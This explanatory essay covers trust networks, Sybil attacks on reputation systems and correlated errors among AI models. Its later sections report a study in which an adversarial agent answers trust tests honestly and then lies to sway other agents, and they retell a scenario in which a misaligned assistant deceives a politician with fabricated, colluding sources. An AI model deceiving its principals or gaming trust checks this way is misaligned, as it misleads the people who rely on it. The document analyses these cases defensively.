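Before Ruth has such a record, she can justifiably rely on someone's recommendation if that person is honest with her about it, recognizes good work in the field, has seen enough of the newcomer's work, and wants roughly what she wants. Her doctor does well on all four when recommending a surgeon, because patients come back after their operations and the doctor sees how they are walking. The same doctor may recommend a financial adviser based on one pleasant dinner together. Goldman's point that proven experts can identify other good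 experts therefore holds mainly within their own field.

Some systems let people express these differences. Levien mentions certificates that declare someone trustworthy but not trusted to vouch for others. PGP users already set their trust in each signer by hand, so accepting a key as genuine doesn't commit them to accepting its owner's signatures. According to *berblom 0.1.0*, the documentation for a program that calculates trust in OpenPGP networks, users can limit how much trust they pass on and how many steps it can travel.

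Scuttlebutt's *Using Trust in Open Networks* observes that distrust is not transitive. If Ruth distrusts a salesman and he tells her to avoid a competitor, she learns almost nothing about the competitor.

Even good recommenders make mistakes, and the mistakes add up along a chain. Suppose each person is right nine times in ten about the next, and one mistake makes the final recommendation worthless. Then 81% of two-step recommendations are sound, but only 59% of five-step ones.

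The network also grows quickly. If each of Ruth's seven sources vouches for ten people, and each of those vouches for ten more, she can hear from up to 770 new people through 77 recommenders. If one recommender in a hundred would vouch for a manipulator, there is about a 54% chance that at least one of the 77 would. Most of the 770 may still be excellent sources, but a manipulator needs only one careless recommender and can search for one. Ruth would therefore be wise to accept recommendations over one or two steps and ignore longer chains, at least when bad advice could seriously harm her.

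### Groups of AI agents

AI assistants have begun to form their own networks. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that Google introduced in April 2025 to standardize how AI agents find and communicate with one another. An assistant on Ruth's list could therefore pass on advice from agents she has never heard of.

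Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied what one hostile agent can do to such a group. They used the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people in a group change their opinions. In each round, agent i's belief becomes

b_i(t+1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i) [α_i b_i(t) + (1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)]

Here s_i is agent i's initial belief, and γ_i is how strongly it holds to that belief. The weight α_i is how much it sticks to its current view when listening to others, and w_ij is the share of its attention to others that goes to agent j.

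Suppose every ordinary agent starts at 0, meaning it rejects a false claim, and the attacker always stays at 1. In each round, ordinary agents give weight 0.2 to their first belief, no separate weight to their current belief, and weight 0.8 to the beliefs of others. A quarter of that 0.8 goes to the attacker and the rest to other ordinary agents. After one round the ordinary agents are at 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, after two at 0.32 and after three at 0.39. Their belief b settles where b = 0.8 × (0.25 + 0.75b), which gives b = 0.5.

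If the ordinary agents give the attacker only a twentieth of their attention, their beliefs settle at about 0.17. Reducing attention to a fifth of its earlier level therefore reduces the attacker's influence only to a third, because the agents still repeat the claim to one another. If they had no attachment to their first belief, they would eventually reach 1 however little attention they gave the attacker.

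Abedini and colleagues compared the model with real conversations among four to eight AI agents, using six language models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The agents answered 200 multiple-choice questions, half on common sense and half on choosing the right software tool, and discussed each for ten rounds. One agent had instructions to defend a wrong answer. The agents weren't told about the equation, but it explained 85 to 98% of the variation in their changing beliefs on average, depending on the language model and task.

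The attacker's success depended heavily on its position. The researchers took questions that the ordinary agents got right when there was no attacker, and measured how often an agent that began with the right answer ended with a wrong one. In groups of six, this happened 65% of the time when the attacker was at the center and all messages went through it, 33% when everyone could talk to everyone, and 24% when the attacker was at the edge and all messages went through an honest agent. Ruth's assistant would be at the center if she let it summarize everything her other sources told her.

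Larger groups generally resisted better. More stubborn agents did too, but stubbornness makes it harder for a group to agree even when nobody is attacking it. The researchers therefore also adjusted how much the agents trusted one another, based on how often each had been right. The system's owner, who knew the correct answers, attached a trust score to each agent's messages and told the other agents to give the scores priority over a simple majority.

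In one version, each agent took a ten-question test, and the square of its accuracy became its permanent score, so 80% correct gave 0.64. In another, every agent began with a score of 0.5, and the owner updated the scores after a random fifth of the questions. A combined version began with the test and continued with the random checks.

The researchers also tried the two versions that included the test against an adaptive attacker, which answered the test questions correctly and lied afterward. The table shows how often the attack succeeded for the five models in this part of the study.

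| Model | No defense | Random checks | Test | Test, adapting attacker | Test and random checks, adapting attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The test helped every model against an attacker that lied from the start, and the random checks helped all but MiniMax-M2.5. But when the attacker adapted, the test alone was much worse than no defense. An attacker that answered every test question correctly got a perfect score, so it outscored any honest agent that had made a mistake, and the other agents had instructions to follow it. Strategic honesty works the same way, but here the attacker needed only ten correct answers to gain trust.

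Adding random checks undid most of this damage. Only two of the five models did better than with no defense, though Abedini and colleagues present the result as a success. Averaged over all five, the attack succeeded 22% of the time, the same as without any trust scores. The test was deliberately hard, because the attacker knew which questions would set its score. The researchers expect random checks alone to resist this trick, since there is no test to prepare for, but they don't report trying them against an attacker that adapts.

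All these defenses depend on an owner who knows enough right answers to score the advisors. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might want to influence only certain decisions, which the test questions don't cover.

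## What stops an attacker from inventing references?

Abedini and colleagues put only one hostile agent in each group, but on an open network an attacker can add as many members as its resources allow, and they can all vouch for one another. A financial adviser's four hundred good reviews may all come from one program using four hundred names. Computer scientists call these false identities Sybil identities, and their use to gain influence a Sybil attack, after a 1973 book about a woman said to have many personalities.

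### Telling two strangers apart

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur asked how a computer on a network can tell whether two strangers are separate parties when it receives only their messages. It can ask an authority that checks identities, test the strangers itself, or rely on what other members say. Douceur showed that without such an authority, the last two methods fail under any realistic conditions.

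Two strangers can prove that they are separate only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone. The computer might send each a puzzle that takes an ordinary machine a minute to solve, and require both answers within that minute. But an attacker whose equipment is a thousand times as powerful as the weakest machine on the network can still pass as a thousand members. The tests also have to happen at the same time, because otherwise one machine could solve puzzles under any number of names, one after another.

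Relying on other members to vouch for newcomers is no safer. If a network admits anyone whom three members vouch for, an attacker with three false identities inside can use them to vouch for any number of others. If 3,000 honest members test newcomers at different times, an attacker with one weak machine can also pass three members' tests under one name, three more under another, and so on, until the network has accepted 1,000 false identities.

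Douceur concluded that a large network would need members with nearly equal resources who all test every newcomer at once, which is unrealistic. Some networks implicitly depend on an authority. For example, a network that treats each internet address as a separate member depends on the organizations that assign addresses, and a change in their rules can break the network's defenses. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers that mention the problem and found that about half either recommended certification or offered no solution.

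Douceur's proof applies to strangers who communicate only through the network. He left direct physical connections out of the model because they already show that someone separate is at the other end. Ruth has met both her sister and her accountant, so she knows they are two people. She can't tell whether the four hundred reviewers are separate people, because she hasn't met them.

### Scores that start from one person

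A reputation score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and treats all members alike. The average of all reviews is one example. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric score can be safe from Sybil attacks.

Suppose a website ranks financial advisers by the ratings that members give one another. A fraudster near the bottom creates a false copy of every member and every rating. Because the two networks are identical, a symmetric score has to rate the false copy of the top adviser as highly as the real one. The fraudster can then use that copy to look for clients. According to Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), no symmetric ranking is safe even from an attacker who can add only one identity.

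Ruth can tell which of the two networks is real because she is in it. A score that starts from her and follows ratings outward reaches the false network only if a real member has rated someone there. Cheng and Friedman showed that some scores of this kind can resist Sybil attacks. EigenTrust also depends on a starting point, since it keeps returning some trust to members chosen in advance.

Suppose Ruth's software treats trust as a flow, as Advogato did, and scores each adviser by the most trust that could flow from her to that adviser. False identities connected to Ruth only through the fraudster can't score higher than the fraudster, because all their trust passes through the fraudster. But the fraudster can overtake a rival by withdrawing a recommendation. If the fraudster scores 5 and the rival scores 7, but 5 of the rival's 7 units come through the fraudster's recommendation, withdrawing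 it cuts the rival's score to 2.

Ranking people by the shortest path from Ruth prevents this. Anyone whose shortest path goes through the fraudster is farther from Ruth than the fraudster is, and so already ranks lower. But one careless recommendation from a close friend then counts for more than ten careful ones from people a step farther away.

Limiting each identity's score also doesn't limit what many identities can do together. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that an attacker can benefit from false identities even if none of them scores higher than the attacker. If Ruth's software delivers messages from anyone with a score of at least 5, the fraudster could create a thousand identities that qualify and write to her from all of them.

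### Counting links to honest people

An attacker can create any number of identities, but each link to an honest person, called an attack edge, requires that person's trust. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) and *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues) describe defenses in which the number of attack edges limits the number of false identities.

In SybilGuard, each member's software sends a message along a random route from friend to friend. Each member always forwards messages from a given friend to the same next friend. When Ruth checks a stranger, her software accepts them only if their routes cross. In a well-connected network, two honest members' routes will almost certainly cross if the routes are long enough, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday.

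As long as Ruth's route stays among honest members, a false identity's route can cross it only after passing over an attack edge. The fixed rule sends all routes that cross the same attack edge along the same path from there on. Honest members along that path register only one identity for each route, and merged routes can differ only in how many steps they have left. The number of false identities that get in therefore depends on the length of the routes, however many the attacker creates.

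In an artificial network of a million honest members, SybilGuard accepted about 2,000 false identities per attack edge. SybilLimit, which uses many short routes instead of one long one, accepted about 10. An attacker in that network would need nearly 100,000 attack edges before false identities outnumbered honest members under SybilLimit, compared with 500 under SybilGuard. In general, SybilLimit's cap per edge grows only with the logarithm of the number of members.

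Short routes are also less likely to enter the attacker's part of the network. With n honest members and g attack edges, a ten-step route from a random honest member crosses an attack edge with probability at most 10g/n. For a million honest members and 10,000 attack edges, that is at most 10%.

Both defenses assume that the social network is "fast mixing", which means that a fairly short random walk could end almost anywhere, wherever it began. Yu and colleagues tested this on data from two social sites, Friendster and LiveJournal, and a database of computer science publications, and found that 10 to 20 steps were enough. Later researchers found real social networks that mix more slowly. Slow mixing is a problem because a close community with few outside ties looks much like a cluster of false identities. If Ruth's grandson moves to a small mountain village, SybilLimit might reject him and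 all his neighbors.

SybilLimit's bound was meant to stop false identities from outvoting a whole network. Ruth needs much stricter protection, because three or four references might be enough to convince her, and a single attack edge lets in about ten false identities.

### Could AI personas make friends at scale?

SybilLimit limits false identities per attack edge, but an attacker can still try to create more edges. SybilLimit assumes that each link represents real-world trust between two people, and faking many such relationships used to take a great deal of work. A con artist who won one person's trust every week would need about 1,900 years to create 100,000 attack edges. Software that held 100,000 conversations at once, with one in ten producing an attack edge each month, would need ten months.

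I made up both success rates, and the second could be far too high. The experiments on AI persuasion measured what people believed or donated after a conversation, which is weak evidence of whether they would vouch for the other party. But some people vouch for others very casually, as Advogato's members did when they certified the fake Stallman account.

How hard it is to create an attack edge depends mostly on what a link means. If a link means that someone accepted a friend request, AI personas have probably already made attack edges easy to create. Software can't create a link that requires two people to have met several times in person, unless somebody is hired to attend the meetings. Ruth could ask her sister to vouch only for people she has met. That would exclude an excellent friend the sister made in an online gardening group, but it would also exclude an AI persona that had spent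 six months discussing roses with her.

Stealing an account can be easier than making friends. If an attacker takes over the account of someone with 200 friends, all 200 links become attack edges. SybilLimit admits about 10 false identities per attack edge, so the attacker could add about 2,000. Requiring friends to have met in person wouldn't help, because they really did meet the account's owner.

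### Praise, slander and changed names

An attacker can also manipulate a reputation system with identities that belong to real people. Suppose ten financial advisers agree to give one another good reviews. Each gets nine, which gives a score of 10/11, or 0.91, by the beta formula. A check for false identities won't find anything wrong. Ruth is better protected if her software counts only reviewers connected to her, but the whole ring still benefits if her accountant knows one of the ten.

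An attacker can also invent complaints about honest advisers. An adviser with 19 good reviews and no bad ones scores 0.95, and 20 false complaints reduce that to 0.49. Ignoring complaints would prevent this but would also protect bad advisers. The question-and-answer site Stack Overflow instead allows negative votes but, as Prost notes, takes one point of reputation from users when they vote against an answer. Such a penalty also discourages honest critics, who may already have reasons to keep quiet. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) mentions an eBay buyer who had trouble with a purchase and received a check from the seller for more than the price, along with a request not to leave a negative comment.

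Friedman and Resnick were mainly interested in people who drop a bad name and start again with a fresh one. In their model, members of a large community meet in random pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything.

When nobody can change names, members can remove the advantage of cheating by cooperating with everyone except known cheaters. If anyone can change names freely and members trust newcomers, someone can cheat in every round under a new name each time and earn 2 per round while honest members earn 1.

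The community can prevent members from cheating each other and returning under new names by making newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that established members cheat them in their first round. A newcomer loses 1 in that round and earns 1 in each later round. An established member who cheats another gains 2, but then has to start again under a new name and lose 1. The cheater earns a total of 1 over the two rounds, instead of the 2 that honesty would have earned.

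Honest newcomers are worse off too. If a tenth of the members are new in each round, and newcomers cooperate with one another, the average payoff falls from 1 to 0.91. Friedman and Resnick proved that a large community can't do much better if members can freely take new names and a few are malicious or make mistakes. In theory, everyone could trust newcomers and agree to stop cooperating once anyone cheats, but then a single accident would end cooperation forever.

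They also quote a report about an online group of some 400 parents whose premature babies were or had been critically ill. A girl who said she was 15 deceived the group for months. Afterward, members agreed to give a coordinator proof that they had premature babies, and the suspicion put off some newcomers, who were presumably parents in need of help.

AI makes dues less effective. A human adviser who spends a year giving Ruth free advice on small matters has given up something valuable, and would have to do so again to start over under a new name. Software can give the same advice to thousands of people cheaply, while building up good records under spare identities. A year of dues would hardly deter a manipulator who hopes for a $12,000 commission on her pension, though it would discourage many honest people.

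An attacker who doesn't want to wait to build a reputation can buy an established identity. *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (Tang, 2008) cites a field experiment by Paul Resnick in which a seller earned 8.1% more on average under an established identity than under new ones. For someone who would otherwise take in $100,000 a year, that is an extra $8,100 a year, so a retiring seller has an identity worth selling. A fraudster might pay more for it than an honest buyer, because one large fraud can bring in more than years of slightly higher prices. After the sale, Ruth would see the same name and the same long record as before.

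### A public registry of AI agents

All these weaknesses matter in ERC-8004, a standard for public registries where AI agents can look up one another's reputations before doing business. The registries run on blockchains, shared ledgers that no single organization controls. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or operator can review it.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and review on three blockchains, from the launch in late January 2026 to May 13. They found 173,473 agents and 155,300 reviews. Most of the agents seem to have been placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

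A reviewer needs a little cryptocurrency to post a review, so the researchers traced who first funded each reviewer's account. If A first funded B, and B first funded C, they put B and C in the same group. They flagged reviewers who shared a source of funds in this way as Sybil identities and removed their reviews.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
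| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of reviews they wrote | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Agents with reviews | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Of these, agents left with no valid review | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared source of money is only indirect evidence of fake reviews. A company might fund accounts for customers who then write honest reviews, and a careful attacker could avoid detection by funding each account separately. But the largest groups look automated. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder financed 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about three quarters of all reviews there. On Base, the researchers found 80 accounts that one operator had funded through a contract. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 did nothing afterward.

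The rule against reviewing one's own agent hardly matters, because an owner can simply open another account. Raising a score is also very cheap. If an agent has n reviews with an average of m, the number of perfect scores of 100 needed to raise the average to 90 is

n × (90 − m) / (100 − 90)

rounded up. An agent with four reviews averaging 85 needs two, which would cost about half a cent on Base. For the median agent on each blockchain, one was enough.

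An attacker can destroy a reputation just as cheaply, because the registry accepts almost any number as a score. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews and an average score of 99.9. Xiong and colleagues calculated that a single score of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

An agent's identity is also a token that its owner can transfer, and its reviews go with it to the new owner. The registry clears the old payment address when this happens, and the transfer is public, so a careful client could discount reviews from before the transfer. A client who looked only at the average rating would miss the change.

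The registry's designers warned that the simple average was open to Sybil attacks. They expected other services to filter the reviews, but the reviewer ratings they had in mind for this didn't exist yet. The stakes were still small. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received about 70 cents in total, though that is 259 times the cost of a false review. The study didn't measure whether anyone had lost money by trusting a false review.

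Reviews cost about twenty times as much on Ethereum as on Base, and a much smaller share of Ethereum's reviews came from flagged accounts. This is consistent with cost deterring false reviews, but the three blockchains differ in many other ways, and 5.5 cents is hardly a serious obstacle.

### Making false references expensive

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every review point to a real transaction, such as a payment. At least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain had no evidence of one. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never paid the way customers normally do there, so they can't have paid that way for the service they reviewed.

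Requiring proof of payment would work better against slander than against false praise, because an attacker would have to buy something from a rival each time it slandered them, but could pay itself to praise its own agent. If a false customer pays $100 and the marketplace keeps 5%, the review costs the attacker $5, since it gets the rest back. That is still about 1,850 times the median cost on Base, so the requirement would stop much of the cheapest abuse. It would also exclude honest reviewers who got a free service or paid in some other way.

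A network could also make reviewers put down a deposit, which they lose if someone proves the review false. Suppose a hundred false reviews would persuade Ruth to make the pension transfer that earns a manipulator $12,000. If every false review led to a lost deposit, each deposit would have to be at least $120 to make the fraud unprofitable. If only one in ten did, each would have to be at least $1,200. Few honest clients would risk that much to review an accountant. Friedman and Resnick raise a similar objection to entry fees, which let a community trust newcomers but keep out people for whom membership isn't worth the fee.

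A registry could also limit how much each reviewer counts. If it used the median score instead of the average, one extreme score couldn't ruin a reputation. An attacker would need about as many reviews as the agent already has, but for the agent with 1,552 reviews, those would cost only about $4.20 at Base's prices. Xiong and colleagues suggest limiting the influence of reviewers who share a source of money. Attackers would then have to find separate sources, which is harder, but a patient attacker could do it.

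Ruth would be better off weighting reviewers by their connection to her. The registry's summary function already requires the user to say whose reviews to include. Her assistant could count only reviewers whom her seven sources know and ignore the thousands of others. For most agents, that would probably leave no reviews. This is inconvenient, but it gives her a more accurate idea of how little she knows about those agents.

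*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) presents a more ambitious system, which limits the damage each malicious user can do, however many users there are. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if their tastes are incompatible. Because the limit applies to each user, it is most useful when one attacker can't create many accounts.

Credentials that show their holder is a distinct person could stop an attacker from inventing references. Friedman and Resnick proposed a version in 1999 called once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. A trusted provider would give each person a single pseudonym for each community, and encryption would keep it separate from their real name. The parents of premature babies could then have stayed anonymous, and someone expelled for deceiving them couldn't have returned under another name.

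The provider still needs a way to tell people apart. Ford and Strauss suggested "pseudonym parties", where people show up in person and each gets one online identity. If all the parties take place at the same time, nobody can attend two, so a rich attacker has no advantage. This also satisfies Douceur's requirement that everyone take the test at once. But the organizers must not hand out extra identities, so Ruth would have to trust them instead of the reviewers.

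People can also rent out their credentials. If a hundred people each lent theirs for $20, a hundred false references would cost $2,000, far more than the 27 cents on Base but much less than the commission on Ruth's pension. Making credentials non-transferable, as some designers propose, prevents open sales, but it can't stop someone from posting whatever a paying customer asks. A permanent identity also makes slander worse, because an honest person with a ruined reputation can't start again.

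If reviewers needed personhood credentials, Ruth would know that a financial adviser's four hundred reviews came from about four hundred different people, each willing to attach their one identity to a review. She wouldn't know whether the adviser was any good. The ten advisers who praise one another would all qualify for credentials too, so she would still want to hear from a client whom somebody on her list had met.

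## What if trusted sources are themselves misled?

If Ruth's doctor has met one of the financial adviser's clients, that client is real, but the adviser may have fooled the client too. Honest people pass on false claims they believe, so their record of honesty doesn't protect Ruth from their mistakes.

The more sources someone trusts, the more likely at least one is to be misled. Suppose Ruth trusts 50 sources, and each has an independent 2% chance this year of being misled about something important to her. The chance that at least one is misled is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With her actual seven sources, it is about 13%.

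Ruth's sources have sources of their own. Suppose everyone listens to 50 people, manipulators directly mislead 2% of the population, and a false claim has a 10% chance of being repeated and believed at each step from one person to the next. Ruth can then expect 0.1 false claims from her own sources (50 × 0.02 × 0.1), 0.5 from the 2,500 people two steps away, and 2.5 from the 125,000 people three steps away. These figures are too high for a real network, where many of the 125,000 would be the same people counted repeatedly. But in this model, Ruth can expect fewer false claims from more distant people only if the chance of a claim being repeated and believed at each step is below 1 in 50.

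### What a message loses and gains when people repeat it

People drop much of a message when they pass it on. AI systems outperformed human debaters mostly because they could say more, but after an evening with a chatbot, Ruth's sister might remember only two or three of its claims. She can't answer Ruth's objections the way the chatbot would have. She may also hesitate to repeat what she now believes, as participants in the conspiracy experiment seemed to.

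But the message becomes more credible to Ruth when her sister repeats it. Suppose Ruth gives a claim a 10% chance of being true. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, hearing it from a stranger whom she trusts at 0.2 raises her belief to 14%, while hearing it from her sister, whom she trusts at 0.95, raises it to 81%. A complicated argument may still lose more persuasive force in the retelling than it gains from her sister's credibility, but "this fund is safe" is short enough to repeat accurately.

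People who know a subject well may stop an error instead of relaying it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for signs that AI errors had spread to human forecasters on Metaculus. It compared the answers of three language models with changes in the human forecasts on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The forecasts did move toward the models' answers, but movement toward the truth was enough to explain this. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them, and less than Ruth's sister has to defer to a chatbot about pensions.

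### When a second believer adds nothing

Ruth could protect herself by waiting until several sources agree. Whether this works depends on how they came to agree. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers, however many there are.

The argument uses Bayes' rule. Suppose Ruth's doctor would endorse a certain claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The doctor's endorsement then multiplies the odds that it is true by 4. If her sister heard the claim from the doctor and agrees, the odds change by a further factor:

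chance that she agrees with the doctor if the claim is true / chance that she agrees with the doctor if the claim is false

If someone always agrees with a doctor, her agreement adds no evidence that the doctor is right. The same is true if she agrees 40% of the time whether or not the doctor is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". But if she looks into the matter, and would agree 90% of the time when the doctor is right and 30% when the doctor is wrong, her agreement triples the odds that the doctor is right. Extra believers therefore add evidence only to the extent that they judge independently, either by finding their own evidence or by testing someone else's reasons. A small group of independent experts can outweigh a much larger group that follows its leaders.

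In *When experts disagree*, David Coady objects that Goldman's principle isn't true in general. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey also challenges the idea that copied opinions are worthless. Someone who copies an answer may first have checked that its author is reliable, and that check is evidence too.

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* answers Lackey well by arguing that agreement counts only to the extent that one couldn't have predicted it. If Ruth didn't know whether her sister would find the doctor trustworthy, she learns something when her sister does. Once Ruth knows that her sister believes whatever the doctor tells her, she learns nothing when her sister repeats the next ten things the doctor says.

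Barnett's account also covers people who have never met. Imagine a million people who tell the sex of a chicken from its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. Even without copying one another, they will all give the same answer about any given chicken because they use the same method, so their shared answer will still be right only 90% of the time.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice with no evidence either way may assume that experts judge independently. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often share some influence. That objection is stronger now, because experts in different fields, such as Ruth's doctor and accountant, used to have few sources in common but may now consult the same AI model.

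### How much ten opinions are worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. The usual formula for that number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of sources and r is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they always coincide. It comes from comparing averages. The average of n independent estimates has 1/n of the variance of a single one, and correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r. Ten sources with r = 0.8 are worth 10/8.2, or about 1.2 independent sources. Adding more hardly helps, since the total can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here.

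Advisors who share an AI model could easily reach a correlation of 0.8. Suppose ten advisors are each as accurate as the model, adopt its answer 90% of the time, and otherwise decide alone. The correlation between any two advisors' errors is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If they follow the model only half the time, the correlation drops to 0.25, and the ten advisors provide as much information as about three independent ones.

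If all 50 sources in the earlier calculation accept all of one model's answers, and that model has a 2% chance of misleading them, the chance that anyone is misled falls from 64% to 2%. But if the model does mislead them, all 50 are misled, and nobody on Ruth's list is left to disagree. If she acts only when two sources agree, the chance that both are misled is 0.04% when they are independent and 2% when they rely on the same model.

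Ruth rarely knows how correlated her sources are. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023) asked how someone in this position can get the best result under the worst possible correlation. With two states of the world and two actions, such as operating or waiting, one best strategy is to use a single source and ignore the rest. This advice is very cautious, and Ruth can do better if she knows, for example, that her sister never uses AI and her doctor does.

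### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Ruth's advisors could use AI models from different companies, but those models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

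The overlap was larger still in a test on Colombian law, where models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user would have had no way of knowing which model that was.

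Two other papers applied the formula directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had newer models choose the better of two answers. The table also includes Spiro's three forecasting models, with their worth calculated using the same formula.

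| Models | Number | Average error correlation | Worth in independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same three plus three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| The same six plus five small open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro (Spiro) | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

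Some of these correlations may be overestimates. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, but many of the questions were ones on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. Spiro's measure includes errors caused by surprises that no forecaster could have foreseen, which make everyone wrong in the same direction. But Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, who face the same surprises.

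Accuracy matters as well as independence. Adding the small models to the six larger ones doubled the number of independent sources, but the vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Ruth shouldn't replace a good advisor with a bad one just for variety.

Unanimous advice is still less reassuring than it looks. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% if their errors had been independent. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a user can't tell whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong. They suggest that too little disagreement can be a warning. Ten independent advisors who are each right 90% of the time should all agree on only about 35% of questions. If Ruth's ten agree on nearly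 everything, her questions may be easy, or her advisors may be relying on the same source.

People seem to find agreement persuasive. In an experiment described in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants who saw the answers of three AI systems switched to the majority's answer more often when all three agreed. Switching made them more accurate on some tasks, but a manipulator who can get sources to agree could exploit this habit.

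### The politician's assistant

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026), an online essay, describes how such agreement might come about. In its scenario, a politician has an AI assistant with an excellent record. It once warned about an infrastructure bill, the politician dismissed the warning, and the state later spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the assistant falsely reports that a longtime human advisor is secretly undermining the politician.

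Over the next month, support for the claim seems to come from everywhere. The chief of staff mentions that the advisor has hardly been at work and leaves much of his job to his own AI. A think tank report fabricated by an AI describes his foreign policy advice as consistently wrong. Angry letters, some from people who don't exist, arrive about an issue the advisor had said to ignore. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the assistant supplies the weakest it can find. In all, six other sources support the claim, and all six trace back in some way to the same AI.

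Suppose the politician starts with a 1% suspicion of the advisor, and each report is four times as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false. The assistant's report alone would raise the suspicion to about 4%. Seven independent reports would raise it to 99.4%. The assistant's good record might justify a ratio higher than four, but that record is about legislation, so it is weak evidence of how well the assistant judges a colleague's loyalty.

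The essay explicitly makes worst-case assumptions: the AI is set on spreading particular falsehoods, further training can't easily correct it, different AI systems collude, and nobody has taken precautions. The AI it considers also outperforms people at every remote job and speeds up AI research a hundredfold.

Part of this scenario can happen with less advanced AI. A comment under the essay recalls a British case in which police banned Israeli fans from a soccer match, citing an earlier visit by their team that an AI had made up. Nobody had set out to deceive the police, but they repeated the false claim under their own name. The local police chief resigned in January 2026.

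Another commenter doubts that the assistant would be so dangerous, because human technical advisors are often biased too, for example by exaggerating threats in their own field, and democracies have survived them. The author replies that those advisors couldn't influence many other decision makers at once, and that politicians still did most of the thinking. The author seems right that human advisors had less reach, since none could also shape what the chief of staff, the think tank and the constituents say. But the commenter's comparison still holds for a politician whose staff don't all depend on the same system.

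The assumption about rival AI systems matters most, because a second assistant could tell the politician that the accusation is false. The essay argues that a rival might be unwilling or unable to expose the lie, and that a politician who saw two AIs arguing might fail to act or just pick a favorite. The measurements of shared errors show that models from different companies make the same honest mistakes, but that doesn't settle whether a rival would repeat a deliberate lie. A lie about one advisor serves one system's aim, and a rival would have no reason to invent it too. A rival that could read the advisor's calendar and the think tank's data might well find the truth.

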